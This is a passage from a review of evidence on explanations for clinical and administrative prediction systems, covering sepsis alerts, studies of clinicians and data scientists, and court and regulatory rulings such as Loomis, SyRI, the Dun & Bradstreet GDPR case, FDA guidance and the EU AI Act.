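| First person to act | A nurse with special training, who phoned the physician | The clinicians treating the patient |
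| Timing | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, for red cards | After a sign of organ failure |
| Share of alerts that were true | 20% of red cards | 38% of evaluated alerts, as judged by clinicians |
| Support for staff | One-to-one training, weekly reports and a committee to settle problems | Meetings with the developers, a feedback button and adjustable alerts |

Duke's experience refutes the claim that clinicians will never use a model whose predictions cannot be explained. It doesn't show whether explanations would have helped, because no group of nurses received them. The higher response to TREWS is not proof that the stars worked, because its alerts were also easier to verify. Mirugwe attributes much of the contrast between TREWS and Epic's model to clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS. That may be right, but, as Mirugwe acknowledges, the two also differed in their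 training data, in what they predicted and in the support hospitals gave them.

Comparing a hospital with its own past does not solve the problem. When Sepsis Watch arrived, the emergency department got a new model, a nurse to chase up treatment, extra training on sepsis and regular reports on its performance, all within a few months. The staff also knew that senior managers had made sepsis a priority. If treatment improved afterwards, any of these could be the reason.

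*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of sepsis models, only three of which measured effects on care or patients in practice. One was a randomised trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment than any of the before-and-after comparisons, but it does not isolate the effect of explaining the alert.

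Sendak and colleagues at Duke decided against a randomised trial because they thought that a small group of intensively trained nurses would carry what they had learned from one group of patients to the other, and that clinicians might struggle to work both with and without the system. Both problems would be smaller in a trial of explanations alone. A hospital with a system like TREWS could keep the model, threshold and training the same on every ward and hide the stars on a randomly chosen half of them.

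## What operators say they want from an explanation

Most operators tell researchers that they want explanations, yet the clinicians at Johns Hopkins had little time to explore the reasons their alert system displayed, and the security analysts in the pilot study rarely opened theirs. In interviews, operators described what they hope to do with an explanation, which helps make sense of this difference.

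For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined software warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected, and the emergency staff imagined a patient who looked generally well but had a high urgency score. The researchers asked how they would judge such an alert and what information would help.

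All ten clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had led to the prediction, so that they could decide whether to order tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was, and suggested that the software could report only results with very high certainty. Intensive-care staff wanted to see what change in the patient's condition had triggered the alert.

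Clinicians had less use for some of the methods that researchers were developing. They thought seeing similar past patients might help with a diagnosis, but not in a department where they had little time. In intensive care, they thought counterfactual explanations would only add to the mental load. Even a correct list of inputs could waste their time, for instance by highlighting the patient's age when the next step would be the same at any age.

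These were ten people at one children's hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning in medicine. Both scenarios involved a surprising alert, which is when a reason is most useful. Some questions were also leading, such as whether it would help to see the measurements that had influenced the model most.

### Who received explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the explanations organisations had put into use went to their own engineers. The study drew on interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described what their organisations had tried. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values. Of the eight uses Bhatt and colleagues list, five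 served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

Some obstacles were technical. One organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their insurance. The calculation took too long, and it often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Other interviewees worried that explanations would reveal private data, or had trouble producing counterfactuals that were possible in real life.

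Explanations also often clashed with what specialists believed, partly because the models had learned misleading correlations. Some organisations therefore had an expert review explanations before users saw them, and many judged an explanation successful if it closely matched expert intuition. This standard is risky because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert. If reviewers pass on only the explanations that look sensible, operators will be reassured even when the model is faulty.

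Engineers can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a tool for additive models, the type from the pneumonia project, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the predictions jump at 38. Although the researchers asked directly about age and income, only four of the 11 identified the problem. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Ten saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but they could have seen this without an explanation tool.

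Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do this. A nurse would probably find the same charts harder to read, but might spot a medical absurdity that a data scientist would miss.

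### What operators would do with a reason

Across the interviews, operators describe four purposes for an explanation, and they call for different information.

| Purpose | Information that would serve it | When the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a surprising alert | The few findings behind the score, with their values and dates, and important facts the model lacked | With the alert, on request |
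| Deciding what to do next | Causes that staff can change, with evidence that changing them helps | With the alert |
| Justifying a decision to others | The patient's own findings in ordinary clinical terms, and the system's record of accuracy | During the decision and afterwards |
| Learning where the system fails | Error rates for different kinds of patient, and what happened after past alerts | In training and regular reports |

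The need to check surprises came up most clearly at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff, from physicians to social workers, a mock-up of software for predicting when treatment would stop controlling the virus. The mock-up showed three illustrative patients at low, medium and high risk, with explanations from LIME. One participant would open the explanation if the software rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was lower, but doubted they would click if they agreed with the rating. Wu and colleagues report that staff most often wanted explanations when they disagreed with the software.

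An explanation can settle a disagreement quickly if it points to something the operator has overlooked. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed and interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried out a model that predicts which of four treatments a patient needs. They found one invented patient, a man afraid of bridges and heights, difficult to assess because he had low totals on all the questionnaires. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the man had answered yes when asked whether he had a phobia. One psychologist had missed that answer ("Oh, didn't see that"), which anyone could confirm in the record.

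However, operators who check only the surprising outputs will miss errors they share with the model. Shared errors were a real possibility in Denmark, where the developers had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. One participant trusted the model more because it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

Many operators also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One HIV clinician could already judge a patient's risk from the amount of virus in the blood and said, "I need something to intervene on." The clinician suggested that if the software attributed 15% of a patient's risk to homelessness, a social worker could try to find the patient housing.

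An attribution method cannot provide all of this. A LIME weight describes how the model's output responds to an input, not what would happen to a patient who moved into a flat. Homelessness might get a large weight because homeless patients have nowhere to receive deliveries of medicine, in which case letting them collect it from the clinic might help as much as housing them. Staff need evidence about treatment and support to choose between these options, and no analysis of the model can supply it. The model behind the mock-up had no data on housing or income, which staff considered important, so a list of what the model lacked would have been useful to them. One participant also wanted to see dates, because an entry about injecting drugs might be years old.

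The Toronto clinicians saw explanation chiefly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. An unfaithful explanation can do this as well as a faithful one, because a colleague may accept a plausible list of symptoms even if the model didn't use them. A junior doctor in Australia, interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), worried that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over somebody's intuition. The patient's test results are a safer basis for an argument than the model's weights, because the results remain true even if the model is wrong.

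To learn where a system fails, operators need information about many cases. The Toronto clinicians did not expect a perfect model, and would accept a less accurate one if they knew why it fell short. They expected to judge it mainly by whether it was consistently right about their own patients. The Danish psychologists wanted evidence of how well their model worked. Kelly and colleagues had tested it on past patients, and it was right for an average of 79% across the four treatments, but the interviews with the psychologists did not include such figures. Without that evidence, the psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases on to a patient interview but not to diagnose anyone. One thought it would be wrong to let it turn patients away.

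### When two explanations of one alert conflict

Explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and the data scientists who reported this had no reliable way to resolve the conflicts. To find out whether such conflicts also trouble clinicians, Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours before the hospital's existing alarm would go off.

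For one patient, two methods each listed three main factors behind the same correct warning. One method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, while the other left it out. For a second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The conflicts did not greatly concern the participants. Twelve of the 14 would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, and work out what was wrong. If the nurse would check the patient after seeing either list, the difference between the lists may do little harm. But three participants thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said information out of context might make them less certain.

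Both warnings were correct, so tolerating a bad explanation did no harm. On a real shift, nurses don't know in advance which alerts are true. At the invented hospital, where five in six sepsis alerts were false, an odd explanation might be a useful clue that the alert was wrong.

### Why people ask for reasons and then skip them

A low rate of use is weak evidence that explanations are worthless. Suppose a nurse handles 200 alerts in a month and opens the explanation only for the 20 that seem surprising. The nurse leaves 90% of the explanations unread but can still truthfully call explanations essential, because those 20 alerts may be the ones where a mistake is most likely.

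In other cases, knowing the reason would not change what the operator does. If hospital policy or common sense requires a bedside check after every cardiac-arrest warning, reading the explanation first only delays the check, and the patient's condition may be more informative. One Danish psychologist would normally look only at the chart of how likely each treatment was, but would "click around" if the case was not clear-cut. Half of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians’ Voice*, similarly found that clinicians were positive about AI tools in general but concerned about how the tools would fit into their work.

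The demand for reasons may also fade. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once users have seen it perform well. None of their participants used AI-based decision support at work, so they were predicting how they would feel about a future tool. Their prediction agrees with what the Hopkins clinicians said after using a real tool for at least six months.

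Some of the stated demand for explanations may also reflect a belief that a responsible professional ought to want reasons. It is easy to say yes to an explanation in an interview, when reading it doesn't take time from a patient as it would during a shift. Interviews alone are not enough to determine how much of the demand comes from this belief.

### What a questionnaire can establish

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026), Jiang, Kong and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai. Unlike most of the interviewees above, these nurses had used a real system for at least three months. It recommends one of four urgency levels for each patient, and the nurse makes the final decision. On a seven-point scale, the nurses rated whether the system gave understandable reasons, whether it suited their work, and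 whether they could question or override it without fear of blame.

Nurses who rated the system's reasons as one standard deviation more understandable had attitudes to the system about 0.39 standard deviations more favourable, with the other two ratings held constant. The equivalent figures were 0.48 for suitability and 0.40 for freedom from blame. A more favourable attitude was linked to a stronger intention to keep using the system, with a coefficient of 0.63. Multiplying the more exact figures, 0.385 and 0.629, gives an implied link of about 0.24 between understandable reasons and intention.

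This does not prove that better explanations lead nurses to use a system more. All nine hospitals had the same system, and the ratings hardly differed between hospitals, so the survey compared nurses' opinions of one product rather than products with better and worse explanations. A nurse who likes the system may rate everything about it highly, including its explanations.

Intention to keep using a system is also a poor measure of good judgement, since a nurse who accepts every recommendation and one who carefully checks each may both have it. Jiang and colleagues had no logs, override rates or patient outcomes, and they call for future studies to include them. The antidepressant experiment did record clinicians' choices, which did not match their opinions of the advice.

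Records of use can show that a nurse accepted a recommendation, but only asking can reveal that the nurse disagreed with it and expected to be blamed for overriding it.

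## What courts and regulators required

Defendants, benefit claimants and customers are affected by their scores and, like operators, may want reasons for them, but they often never see the scores. Some legal rules concern what operators must be able to understand, and others concern what the people scored can demand.

### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

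Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the inputs. Loomis argued that this stopped him from checking the accuracy of information used to sentence him. He also objected that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS considered his sex.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of the defendant's arguments and held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing without violating due process, provided the judge observes certain limits. The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

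The court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

1. the company has used its trade-secret claim to withhold how it weights factors and calculates scores;
2. the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
3. some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
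4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
5. its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings describe the tool in general and don't explain to the judge or the defendant why that defendant scored high. The court thought Loomis had enough information because he saw the same report as the judge and could check its list of 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could find a wrong number of arrests this way, but not a badly chosen weight in the scoring.

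The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed the software counted sex as a risk factor, while the state maintained that the software only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was true.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because it depends on what the judge would have decided without the score. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the court accepted this. But people can misjudge their own reliance, as the antidepressant experiment suggested.

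Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. She wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also cited a study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. Short rule lists later matched COMPAS on the Florida data too, so a court could reasonably have asked whether it needed a secret tool.

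### A secret fraud model

The Dutch government's SyRI system looked for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law by linking files from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and other bodies. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing and property. If the combined data suggested a higher risk of fraud, the system produced a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The authorities could keep the report for up to two years and had no duty to tell the person.

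The state described a simple model in which each risk indicator earned points, less probable indicators earned more, and a total above a fixed cut-off counted as a potential hit. A person could probably have followed such a model on paper. But the state kept the indicators secret, so the judges could not check its description. It feared that citizens would adjust their behaviour, the same argument that vendors make about gaming.

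In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled against the state in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It found that the provisions on SyRI breached Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life, and declared that they had no binding effect on the organisations that had sued or on the people they represented. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficient reason to interfere with privacy, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". They also objected to the amount of data involved and to the lack of an independent review before each project.

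The court found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model worked. The government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, which the court did not consider necessarily unlawful in itself. But because SyRI used risk profiles and could combine so much data, the court saw a danger that it would make biased links, for example with low income or an immigrant background. Officials checked for false positives before issuing reports, but the court did not think this was enough, because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

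The court objected to the lack of insight into SyRI's model "or at least" of other safeguards to make up for it, so a secret model with strong independent checks might have been upheld. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke the EU's data protection rules. It also declined to order the state to disclose the model, pointing out that the claimants could seek disclosure through the administrative courts.

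### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, the part of an EU law that sets out its reasons, which left doubt about whether people had a right to one.

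An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

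In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell from it which of their data the company used.

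An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to hand over its mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year. The EU judges held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it has the same weakness, because a company could mention one change that would have reversed the decision and leave out others.

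A post hoc explanation that misstates how the model reached its result would not meet this standard, however plausible or clear, because the standard refers to what was "actually applied". In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the result it reported to her differed from the profile behind the refusal.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot decide alone what to withhold. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion.

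The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to leave out most triage systems, since a nurse or an official makes the final decision. But in an earlier ruling, in 2023, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If courts apply the same reasoning outside contracts, people affected by a score that staff nearly always follow could be entitled to an explanation.

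### When a clinician can check the software

US law on clinical software asks what the operator can review. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

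1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

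Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The Act therefore let vendors avoid device regulation if clinicians could check the recommendations for themselves, but it never obliged vendors to explain anything to clinicians. A model that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it counts as a device whatever explanation comes with it.

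FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed it, whose data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too. FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the logic applied to their patient, but it does not ask for the model's weights or for any particular explanation method. Much of this information would fit on a sheet like the one Duke gave its staff about Sepsis Watch.

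FDA has changed its reading of the Act more than once. Its final guidance of September 2022 exempted much less software than its 2019 draft, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease or supported time-critical decisions did not meet the third condition, according to the National Law Review. STAT reported at the time that FDA wanted to regulate sepsis warnings as devices, according to a headline quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

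FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The new text is more lenient about software that offers only one recommendation, as FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of FDA's examples is software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under FDA's oversight if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

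Urgency now counts mainly under the fourth condition, a change that the National Law Review also describes. FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alert on a hospital ward would probably fail this condition, even if it accurately listed every finding behind it. The guidance is not binding, so a vendor may try to satisfy the Act in another way.

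### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for operators and for people affected by decisions. These rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems used for welfare benefits, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. In the Act, a "provider" develops the system and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must act | For whom | What it requires |
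|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | Staff who oversee the system | A design that lets staff understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

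Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that helps staff remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to resist it.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, so the right to an explanation still applies when a human makes the decision, whereas human involvement can remove it under the GDPR. But Article 86 applies only to listed uses and to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also requires less than a full account of the model. An agency might comply by stating that a score prompted an investigation and that undeclared income led to the loss of benefits, without explaining the score.

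The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The amended Act gives the current dates.

### Whether reasons let people catch errors

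The fourth condition of the Cures Act and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act rest on a similar assumption, that operators who can see the basis for a recommendation will be better able to reject it when it is wrong. The experiments with professionals provide little support for that assumption. In the randomised test of biased models, for example, heat maps that highlighted bones instead of lungs did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy.

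The FDA notes that automation bias grows when people have to act quickly. But the clinicians in that test followed bad predictions even though they were working from written cases, with no other patients waiting. Keeping urgent software under device regulation therefore addresses only some of the risk.

The Wisconsin warnings are the same in every report, so they cannot show the judge which scores are wrong. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people corrected the model more when a message pointed out that a particular apartment was unusual. The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but cited no evidence that they would.

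Information about the whole system, which makes up much of what FDA recommends, may help operators more than an explanation of each output. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue that a doctor can assess an unexplained model much as they would assess a drug trial, by looking at how researchers tested it and whether the patient resembles the people in the data. They discuss the objection that models are less likely than drugs to work in new settings. An eye-disease model that had beaten specialists during training could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They reply that transparent development and testing would reveal such problems, and that explaining each output would not guarantee that a model works elsewhere. The 34 publications they reviewed were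 divided on whether clinical AI must be explainable, with no trend over time.

The best defence of a right to explanation holds even if operators catch no errors. CK needed to know why the agency had rejected her, even if nobody at the phone company ever questioned its scores. The person judged also has more time than a busy operator, a stronger reason to look for mistakes and detailed knowledge of their own life. Similar independent knowledge probably helped Allegheny's call screeners resist wrong scores. Reasons also let a court or regulator hold an organisation to account for a rule that harms many people, even though each of them might see only one odd decision.

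This defence works better for credit scoring than for sepsis detection. Someone refused credit can apply again, but a patient whose sepsis the software misses has no alert to contest and may die before they can complain.

An explanation used to contest a decision also has to be more faithful to the model than one used at the bedside. A nurse who doubts the reasons given for an alert can examine the patient, but a customer who has been refused may have no other evidence of what the model did. A company that wants to avoid a dispute has an incentive to choose the most harmless-sounding explanation. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets is a partial check, because an authority that receives the real formula can compare it with what the company told the customer.
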